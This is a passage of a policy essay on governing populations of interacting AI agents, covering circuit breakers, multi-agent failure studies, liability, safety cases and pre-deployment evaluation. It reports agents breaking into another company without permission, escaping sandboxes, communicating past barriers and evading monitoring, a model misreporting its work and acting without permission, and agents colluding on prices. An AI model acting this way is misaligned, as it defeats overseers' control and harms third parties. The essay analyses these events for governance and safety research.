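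High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The increased volume made the selling program sell faster. The futures price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, even though each program was doing roughly what its owner had built it to do.

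At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. The exchanges and the regulator for brokers later cancelled those trades.

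In June 2010 regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013 price bands replaced that rule, and a revised market-wide rule halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%. The market-wide rule halted trading on four days in March 2020. The price bands have not always worked smoothly. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and dealers then struggled to work out what the funds were worth.

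The precedent favours the governance view in one important respect. The five-second pause worked without anyone having to predict the crash or know which programs were trading or why, and it worked on a combination of programs that no tester had ever assembled.

But a futures exchange is much easier to stop than an agent population. The exchange has an operator, known members and a single place where trades happen, whereas agents halted in one market can carry on in another. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. An exchange can also detect trouble from its prices, since a fall of 5% in five minutes is plainly abnormal. No measure works as well for agents that write code, hire one another or exchange private data. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades. Chan and colleagues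 propose similar "rollbacks" to undo an agent's actions, which might work for a mistaken payment or a deleted file, but not for a trade secret that a rival has already learned.

### Acting after the harm

Critics of this approach say its basic weakness is that a circuit breaker trips only after something has gone wrong. Investors had already sold shares for a penny before the exchanges stepped in. Legal Theory Blog's *Booth on the Algorithmic Crowd* (2026) outlines an article in which Lincoln Booth finds a similar gap in the rules for British and European markets. Trading systems under separate control can each behave lawfully and still endanger the whole market if they rely on the same models or signals, and trading venues can respond once the effects appear. Even a few minutes' delay may matter, because a harmful tactic that doubles its users every five minutes will have four times as many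 after ten.

The objection applies to only some of the safeguards. An identity check happens before an agent enters, and a payment held until delivery prevents the loss instead of repairing it. Where harm accumulates, a late halt still prevents most of it. A price cartel that an overseer breaks up after a day does far less damage than one that lasts a year. It also seems unfair to hold these safeguards to a standard that testing before release doesn't meet either.

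The other half of the objection is that the safeguards themselves need testing, which was also the funders' reason for putting testbeds first. The defenders largely agree. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls for supervised pilots, such as on a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles, and for gradual rollouts of anything larger. Tomašev and colleagues want friendly testers to attack the market continuously, and trading to halt if a weakness is serious enough. In ARIA's Arena, agents will run small businesses that sell real products, while other teams earn rewards for breaking the system. ARIA first planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects early 2027. The two camps evidently read each other's work, since Schmidt Sciences names *Distributional AGI Safety* and ARIA's programme among the inspirations for the $10 million call.

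They still disagree about what a test is for. Testing a payment rule against many kinds of agents, including hostile ones, can give results that stay useful after the agents change. This is probably the most valuable contribution testing can make to an open population, but it doesn't solve the problem of capture. Whoever runs the central directory of identities can shut out a competitor or protect a friend, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that a powerful group of agents could also take it over. A technical test can check whether the directory resists forgery, but it can't predict whether the operator will be honest years later.

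The reply is weakest where one action does irreversible harm. Once an agent has published stolen medical records, lowering its reputation or taking its bond won't make them private again. Tomašev and colleagues would require a person to approve such actions at a gate on the edge of the market. They admit that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people at the gate, so the market would have to keep requests few enough for people to read.

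## The case that safe single agents and ordinary engineering are enough

A security engineer might protect the medical records more simply by never giving the agent access to them. People who think safe single agents and ordinary engineering are enough would take the same approach everywhere and fix faults as they appear.

Nobody seems to defend this whole case in print. Developers' confidence in single-agent safety is mostly implicit in what they choose to test. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, but they don't think safe models are enough. Their 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, compares building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Other parts of the case rest on studies of failed agent teams and on experiments at Anthropic, but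 the researchers who did that work draw less reassuring conclusions from it.

### One owner who can stop everything

Most agent teams still work for a single principal, as the Cooperative AI Foundation concedes in its June 2026 funding call, which is about agents with different principals. A single owner can read the agents' messages, change their instructions and switch them all off. The owner can also have the agents treat one another as tools, so that one sends a well-defined request and another returns a well-defined result. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents already work together efficiently this way, but struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

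Google gave an example in May 2026, when it announced that a few dozen subagents had built an operating system for $916.92 in fees. In an earlier run the agents had appeared to cheat, so the team added safeguards and ran the task again. It also used software to kill and restart stuck agents. This was ordinary debugging and required no theory of agent populations. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues are sceptical of the result itself. The "single prompt" behind it was thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents copied an existing system.

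This part of the case would be much weaker if owners with full control regularly failed to notice what their agents were doing. In at least one bad case, OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission and broke into another company. According to Ezra Klein, cited in *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026), none of the agents ever tried to check in with a human.

Critics also reply that a single-principal system rarely operates in isolation. A team of coding agents downloads software that other people's agents may have written, and a retailer's purchasing agent may deal with a supplier's agent. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a scenario in which two agents work on a shared task on Moltbook and one tells the other about its owner's current clients. Some software for running agent teams now supports messages to agents elsewhere. *MAESTRO* (2026), a toolkit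 for testing such teams, notes that the effect of these different channels on failures remains largely unexplored.

An engineer would answer that agents should treat all outside input as untrusted, as web servers do. This is good advice against hidden instructions, but it helps less with price collusion, because a retailer has to respond to its suppliers' prices even if their agents colluded to set them.

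### Failures that look like bad management

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records of seven popular frameworks, which are ready-made programs for running several agents together. In one, ChatDev, the agents play the staff of a software company. With the help of expert annotators, the researchers identified 14 kinds of failure in 150 records. The annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model labelled most of the full collection of 1,642 records.

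The 14 kinds fall into three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the shares from the first version of the study, which drew on just over 200 records. The shares changed only a little in the larger collection.

| Category | Examples | Share at first | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores its role, repeats a finished step or doesn't know when to stop | 42% | 44% |
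| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information or doesn't ask for clarification | 37% | 32% |
| Checking the work | The team stops too early, or approves a faulty result | 21% | 24% |

An owner can address many of these failures. Clearer roles for ChatDev's agents raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a more thorough redesign raised it by 15.6 points, both without changing the model. Cemri and colleagues don't expect better models to remove the rest, because even an organisation of capable people can fail badly if its structure is flawed. Their study therefore supports ordinary engineering but undermines the idea that good single agents are enough.

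The shares are rough. An agent that ignores its role counts as a design failure, though a better model might have followed it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a single failure often has several plausible causes, and the one an observer picks depends on their perspective.

Later work mostly supports the case for ordinary engineering. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) presents evidence that a fixed system tends to fail in a limited number of recurring ways, so its owner can learn from past failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that engineers could predict a system's likely failures from its configuration alone. In one of its cases, the later agents in a chain settled on a confident probability without checking that the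 earlier ones had found any real evidence. An engineer could see that risk in a diagram of the system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) replaces the general list of failures with one drawn from each system's own records, because tools and roles differ so much between systems. Some faults have little to do with AI, as when one of the frameworks in *MAESTRO* failed because a disk was full.

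Failure is still very common, though. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) ran three frameworks once each on 200 web tasks, most of them from a benchmark's hard set, and at least 536 of the 600 runs failed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers 3,211 failed runs. Fifty were enough to reveal all the broad categories of failure, but finding the rare failures took far more. A company's testers would therefore soon find the common faults, but might find the rare ones only after release.

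*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes redundancy as a remedy, with several agents doing the same step and the system using their consensus. If five agents each make a mistake 5% of the time, independently, a majority will be wrong only about 0.12% of the time. The gain disappears if they share a model and its mistakes, as with the fraud-detection agents.

All these studies count a run as a failure when the team doesn't complete its task. Agents that fixed prices and earned their owner a larger profit would count as a success. The studies therefore provide good evidence about failures that the owner dislikes, but almost none about harm to anyone else. The evidence would also be much less convincing if there kept being serious incidents in which every agent followed its instructions and every check passed, as with the two purchasing agents and their $9,999 orders.

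### Better models and fewer rules

Newer models may also need less supervision when they interact. In Anthropic's experiments, newer Claude models were better at spotting liars and more often agreed on a truce when their instructions conflicted, without special rules for doing so. This fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will fade. An agent that can work out what another is trying to do can often avoid interfering with it.

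But the agents in those conflicts were all copies of the same model, so it is unclear how well Claude would get along with other companies' agents. The ability to reach a truce can also serve whatever goals the agents have, including forming a price cartel. Anthropic itself concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level".

Progress between models can replace special rules only if each new model treats other agents at least as well as its predecessor did. In Vending-Bench Arena, the misconduct that disappeared with Opus 4.8 came back in a later model. Defenders of single-agent safety can reply that training caused both changes, so the developer can correct the conduct in the single agent. They are probably right, but the developer knew what to correct only because somebody had tested the agents together.

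### Time to learn

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan's slides of the same name divide the process into stages. A developer trains a language model, a company turns it into a product such as a code editor, a few people start using it, and much later organisations rearrange their work around it. Each stage is slowed by its own constraints, including reliability, safety, the reorganisation of firms, and laws.

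On this account, a retailer will wait before letting an agent sign contracts with strangers, even once the agent is able to. The finance chief must first trust the agent, the accountants must know how to record its orders, and somebody must settle who pays for its mistakes. Meanwhile, other firms can watch how the early adopters fare.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan argued against restricting what AI companies may release and in favour of resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, the successful response was better browsers, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no human can match have been freely available for years and have become core tools for defenders. They acknowledge that the transition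 was rough, and that for a while a 15-year-old could bring down leading shopping sites.

They still support testing, and think that voluntary evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare if done well. They also want developers to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center's (2026) summary of their proposal.

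Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption is about jobs and the economy, and it only partly covers agent populations. For misuse, they rely on the balance between attackers and defenders, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption by firms therefore doesn't keep hostile agents out of a market. It also doesn't hold back individuals, who can send an agent to Moltbook without a finance chief's approval. In *Into the mist*, Clark (2026) expects companies to lose all control of such agents once models that anyone can download are good enough to run them, after which only the supply of computing power would limit their spread. In the guide to their essay on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI's effects on society are emergent and hard to predict from the technology alone. This is a problem for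 anyone who hopes to judge a population by testing its members.

In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He adds that he isn't losing sleep over it. For agent populations, a much smaller surprise would be enough to overturn the framework. If large firms let their agents commit money to strangers' agents within a few months, the practice would be common before insurers had a year of claims to learn from. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies the length of each wave of deployment as the question that decides whether the essay's argument holds, and oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes the essay's measures of how fast AI is spreading.

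### Who pays for the harm

Time to learn is useful only to people who have a reason to learn. A company whose agents lose its bulk discounts has one. Owners also have a reason to learn from harm their agents do to other people, because courts can hold them liable for it. The Casualty Actuarial Society explains that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, so the law attributes their actions to their owners.

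Insurers can turn the risk of a lawsuit into a cost that firms notice now. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that when this goes well, firms adopt safeguards to get lower premiums, the safeguards become cheap standard practice, and more firms can afford to use the technology. This is probably the best argument that ordinary institutions will cope without a new science of agent populations.

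However, a firm bears little of the cost when harm from its agent spreads across a population. Suppose 1,000 shops use purchasing agents built on the same model, and each agent's panic-buying costs every shop, including its owner, $20 a year. One agent then costs its owner $20 and the other shops $19,980. If a fix costs $5,000 a year, no shop will buy it to save $20, even though each would avoid $20,000 in losses if they all bought it. Every shop could therefore test its agent thoroughly, find the fault and still have good financial reason not to fix it.

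Liability can change this. If the courts made each owner pay a share *s* of the harm to others, the fix would be worth buying when

20 + 19,980*s* > 5,000

and so when *s* is above about 25%. But a shop would have to trace $20 of its losses to one agent among a thousand, and then sue over $20. Even for larger losses, Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, singles out foreseeability and causation as the two points on which AI strains existing tort law. Strict liability would spare victims from proving that the owner was careless, though they would still have to show whose agent did the damage. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that it could greatly increase what the people it protects pay to insure against injury, and leave them worse off if the gain in safety is smaller than that.

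Insurers have meanwhile been retreating from AI, judging by the title of the CSIS article. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists eight components insurers would need to cover agents sustainably, including incident data, catastrophe models and monitoring. Much of this still has to be built. For the most extreme losses, it proposes instruments such as catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

One argument for relying on ordinary institutions is that liability law and insurance have adapted to new technologies before, and that repairing them is cheaper than simulating whole markets. That may well be true for losses that a victim can see and trace. But insurers learn what a risk costs largely from past claims, so some people will have to suffer losses before premiums can discourage the behavior that causes them.

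## The case that deployment should wait for evaluation

People who want deployment to wait argue that release should depend on passing a test when the potential harm is hard to reverse and tests for it lag behind. For example, insurance cannot undo a leak of medical records. Supporters of waiting don't accept that everyone else should learn about such harms from what happens to early victims.

Most of them concern single models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, gives priority to risks that are severe and "instantaneous or irremediable", and requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability in such an area. The same rule extends naturally to a population of agents, but would be much harder to carry out.

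### What waiting has to achieve

Suppose a group of hospitals wants its agents to exchange patients' records with insurers' agents. With probability *p* the combination would leak records on a large scale, at a loss *L* that nobody can undo. A test would find the fault in time with probability *d*. The test takes *t* months, and each month of delay costs *c* in slower treatment and extra paperwork. Leaving aside false alarms, waiting is worthwhile when

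*pdL* > *ct*

If *p* is 5%, *L* is $200 million and *d* is 80%, the test saves $8 million on average. A three-month delay at $2 million a month costs $6 million, so the hospitals should wait. If the test would catch only half of such faults, it saves $5 million and they shouldn't. If the agents could only mix up payments, and the hospitals would recover 90% of the money, *L* falls to $20 million and even a test that catches 80% of faults saves just $800,000.

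For an open population the doubtful term is *d*, because a tester who cannot assemble the real population may well miss the fault. Supporters can answer that the hospitals should then wait for a better test, but waiting helps only if somebody is building one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point about AI in general in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents. He favours it now because researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

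### Pauses, stages, safety cases and audits

Pausing work gives people time to test or repair a system, but they learn nothing about it from the pause itself.

A staged release starts with a few users and adds more as evidence comes in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: sandboxed research, use by the company's own employees, and release to customers, with a safety review before each move. This approach works well for faults that appear at small scale but badly for those that appear only at large scale, such as a price cartel that forms only once most shops use agents.

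A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so if the argument is poor, the system is not deployed, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. For a market of purchasing agents, the main claim might be that serious price-fixing will occur on fewer than 1% of trading days. The operator would have to show that its simulated market resembles the real one, and that it would notice a cartel and halt it before much money changed hands. Because the argument holds only for a given context, the operator would have to revise it whenever a new model took a large share of the trade.

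*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes such arguments for decisions to develop or deploy a system. It addresses companies that build frontier systems but not those that build products on top of them, even though the product companies are often the ones that combine agents into groups.

In an outside audit, people who don't work for the developer check its evidence or conduct. They may well find a flaw in a safety case, but they can stop a release only if someone gives them or a regulator the power to stop it.

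### What OpenAI stopped, and when it started again

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the runs resume one by one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards in smaller-scale training.

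In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. Some reached the live internet, and some found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

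OpenAI said it had fixed these flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses on 22 October, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A large developer can evidently stop for a particular repair and restart within weeks. But OpenAI alone decided when each pause should end, and the repairs were to its own research environment.

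The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a test that stopped a release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal in September, in an interview that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI found these problems by testing one model. An agent that oversteps its permission would presumably cause problems for others in a market too, so the decision probably protected more than the model's own users.

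That same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, since each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Several senior managers would review each case, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that any one of them could veto the run. The run would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and would not proceed if the rate exceeded a set level. These rules would have applied to the unreleased OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement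 learning, not deployment.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons to slow down. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, and the July attack convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do enormous damage. He fears that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

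He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, as some banks do with their supervisors. Democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on speed. Finally, they would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

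By mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to many of Anthropic's internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, but it cannot veto METR's findings. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

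The ban on customer data considerably limits the evaluation of agent populations. An evaluator inside Anthropic can watch a thousand of the company's own agents work together, but would need records of customer activity to see how customers' agents treat other firms' agents.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would assess risks before they train, use or release powerful models. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models and could block unsafe ones, while embedded evaluators would check the companies' conduct. The law would also require better safeguards before capabilities pass certain limits. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*,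 quotes Amodei comparing this delay to a control rod in a reactor.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of that wait. It also postponed pre-training (the first stage of training) for its next frontier model from November to January. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay.

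Some critics doubt that the testing would stop much. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major laboratories already test their models before release and use outside testers. He worries that a company determined to game a required risk report could do so, and that no one has explained who would judge whether a report is good enough. CNA reports that experts also worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

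Amodei's five principles apply to individual companies and their models, even though one of his two reasons to slow down came from a swarm of agents. Embedded evaluators could study a swarm that one company runs, but none of the principles would require anyone to test how that company's agents interact with a competitor's.

### Which rules reach interacting agents

Existing law has much the same limit. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could spread widely because of what the models can do. The accompanying code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, comes closest to addressing interaction. It lists a model's tendency to collude, miscoordinate or come into conflict with other AI systems as possible sources of risk, the same failures that Hammond and colleagues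 describe. A signatory must decide before release whether its model's risks are acceptable, but it examines the tendencies of its own model rather than a market in which many models interact.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A million agents that each cheat a customer out of $2,000 would do $2 billion of damage, but probably no single incident would meet either threshold. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and Lawfare notes that both laws apply to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with them as a transparency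 bill. Amodei has considered transparency laws inadequate since at least June.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, likewise applies to "covered models". That makes sense for a developer, since it trains models one at a time and can be asked about each, but it leaves groups of interacting agents for someone else to evaluate.

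Two efforts that deal with agents directly go further, but both are voluntary. Singapore's framework for agentic AI advises organisations to test their agents individually and together, so it covers systems assembled from several agents. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for how agents identify themselves and communicate securely, which are part of the infrastructure an open population of agents needs. Neither effort requires anyone to test an open population before agents may join it.

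| Rule | What it covers | Interacting agents | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The most capable models, one by one | Only through each model's own tendencies, in the code of practice | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI systems for listed uses such as hiring | Possibly within one system, not across a market | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use |
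| California, SB 53 | Large developers' frontier models | No separate duty | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers' frontier models | No separate duty | From January 2027 |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Yes, within an organisation's system | Since January 2026, voluntary |
| NIST's work on agents | Security, identity and communication | Yes, through shared standards | In progress, voluntary |

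New American legislation may not close the gap. In September, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national rules based on capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, proposes that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model passes a set capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. But a thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one copy, so deploying more copies would not trigger a threshold based on perplexity.

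### Who would answer for a population

Suppose purchasing agents built on four companies' models form a price cartel in an online marketplace, although each model passed a review before release. Each developer can correct the fault in every copy of its model at once, which is a good reason to hold the developers responsible. But none of them could have simulated the whole market without its competitors' models, and they may see little of what their customers' agents do.

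The shops that own the agents chose the instructions, and the law generally attributes the agents' actions to the shops, though one shop among thousands could hardly have foreseen the cartel or stopped it alone. Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside new rules, with companies responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. But if every shop and developer took reasonable care, the customers who overpaid might recover nothing.

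The marketplace's operator seems the best candidate to prepare a safety case for the market as a whole, because it sets the rules, sees the trades and can turn agents away. It could submit the case to an outside auditor and require each developer to supply a model for joint tests. The auditor would have to be independent of the operator, because an operator that earns a fee on every sale has a reason to let the cartel trade.

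The open internet has no operator. Only a public authority could plausibly fill that role, and it would need data from many platforms and the power to slow agents across all of them. None of the rules in the table assigns anyone that duty. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body might at least let testers run the three companies' models together.

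Supporters of waiting have several replies to the objection that approving each model separately does not test the population of agents. The first is that the population may be less varied than it looks. If four models power nearly all the agents in a market, and testers vary each model's share in steps of ten percentage points, there are only 286 possible mixes. A regulator could test a sample of these. Still, running every mix 300 times, at 400 agent-hours per run as in the earlier example, would take about 34 million agent-hours, even without accounting for differences in instructions and tools. Hostile owners could also run modified open models that no regulator had reviewed.

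Another reply is that a gate could limit the size of a market instead of the release of a model. An operator could admit 100 agents, look for cartels for a month, and then admit 1,000. This staged release doesn't require the operator to know in advance at what size problems begin. It is less clear whether the operator could shrink the market again once shops depended on it.

The third reply is an analogy with aviation. Amodei cites the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects aircraft before they carry passengers, as a pattern for AI testing. The same agency also runs air traffic control, because airworthy planes can still collide, but inspections remain useful. Supporters can likewise accept that requiring models to pass evaluation before deployment is not enough on its own and still want the requirement, though they then also need the live controls recommended under the governance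 view.

### What delay costs

President Trump warns that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His administration has preferred voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, welcomed the accord but argued that the public could be in danger if one company backed out of such promises. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) says that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

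Amodei replies that the United States can take the time to be careful if it keeps advanced chips, and remote access to data centres, out of China's hands. A simpler reply for agent populations is that the race with China is mainly about who builds the most capable model, and making purchasing agents wait before they trade with strangers doesn't stop anybody from training one. The wait does hold back revenue that helps pay for training, so deployment and training are not entirely separate.

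Precautions burden companies even without a race. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements, and estimated that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. It also complained in November that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. This is an argument for common rules, which would remove the least careful company's advantage. Lawfare reports that startups also dispute whether the revenue thresholds in the state laws spare them the burden of compliance.

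Delay also harms people who never use an agent. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it would delay benefits such as cures. Thezvi would like him to say whether he would still reject an indefinite pause if every country joined. Others want to go further than pacing AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

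For agent populations, the most troubling drawback of waiting for evaluation is that the wait might never end. A developer that must pass a test for dangerous hacking skill knows roughly what it has to do, but a marketplace operator required to prove that its agents are safe together might wait years for somebody to invent the test. A regulator could let the market open after 90 days unless a tester has found a serious fault. This would limit the delay, but it would return the burden of proof to the testers, who would have only 90 days to meet it.

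## Whether safe agents make a safe group

How much the testers would have to do in those 90 days depends on whether safe agents always form safe groups. If they did, testers could examine one agent at a time and ignore the rest of the market.

A property composes in a given setting if any group of agents that each have it also has it as a group. Some properties compose by arithmetic. If each of the 69 agents in Anthropic's office market can spend at most $100, together they can spend at most $6,900. Privacy doesn't compose this way. Suppose three hospital agents answer a stranger's questions about the same patient, and one gives her birth date, another her postcode, and the third the date of her operation. The three answers together might identify her, even though no single one does.

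Those agents behave as they would in a test, and the harm comes from how their answers combine. Groups can also fail because agents behave differently in a group than alone. For example, a pricing agent can't form a cartel in a test where it is the only seller. Researchers have found several counterexamples to the claim that safe agents always make a safe group. It is harder to say how often safe agents make an unsafe group, and what determines whether they do.

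### A thousand agents that each fail 1% of the time

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. The group will average 10 mistakes a day, whether or not the mistakes are independent. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, and almost every day will have fewer than 20 mistakes.

Now suppose the mistakes are correlated. With a pairwise correlation of *r* and a failure rate of *p*, an agent fails with probability *p* + *r*(1 − *p*) when another agent has failed. If *r* is 0.1, this is 10.9% instead of 1%. To find the variance of the total, add a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) for each of the *n* agents and a covariance of *rp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs:

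Variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

| Correlation | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

With full correlation, no agents fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the other day. Testing the agents one at a time would give the same result for every row of the table, because it measures *p* but not *r*.

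How often the worst days come depends on the whole distribution of daily failures, not just its variance. A common model, the beta-binomial, lets the failure rate vary from day to day. With a correlation of 0.1, it predicts no failures on about 65% of days and 100 or more on about one day in 40. A company that watched its agents for only a day or two could easily conclude that they were safer than they are.

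Correlation between the agents' mistakes matters a great deal if people can cope with a few mistakes but not with many. A hospital pharmacist, for example, can catch 10 wrong prescriptions by hand but not 1,000. Correlation matters little if ten mistakes do ten times the harm of one.

Testers can estimate *r* by putting two agents in the same situation and counting how often both fail. Independent agents would both fail once in 10,000 trials, and agents with a correlation of 0.1 about once in 900. A few thousand paired trials would usually reveal the difference.

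Writing after the Hugging Face break-in, Anderson describes two ways failures might become correlated. A bad idea can pass from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository or a popular website, can set off many agents at once. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another model family. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to limit, but he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

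### Agents that make the same choice

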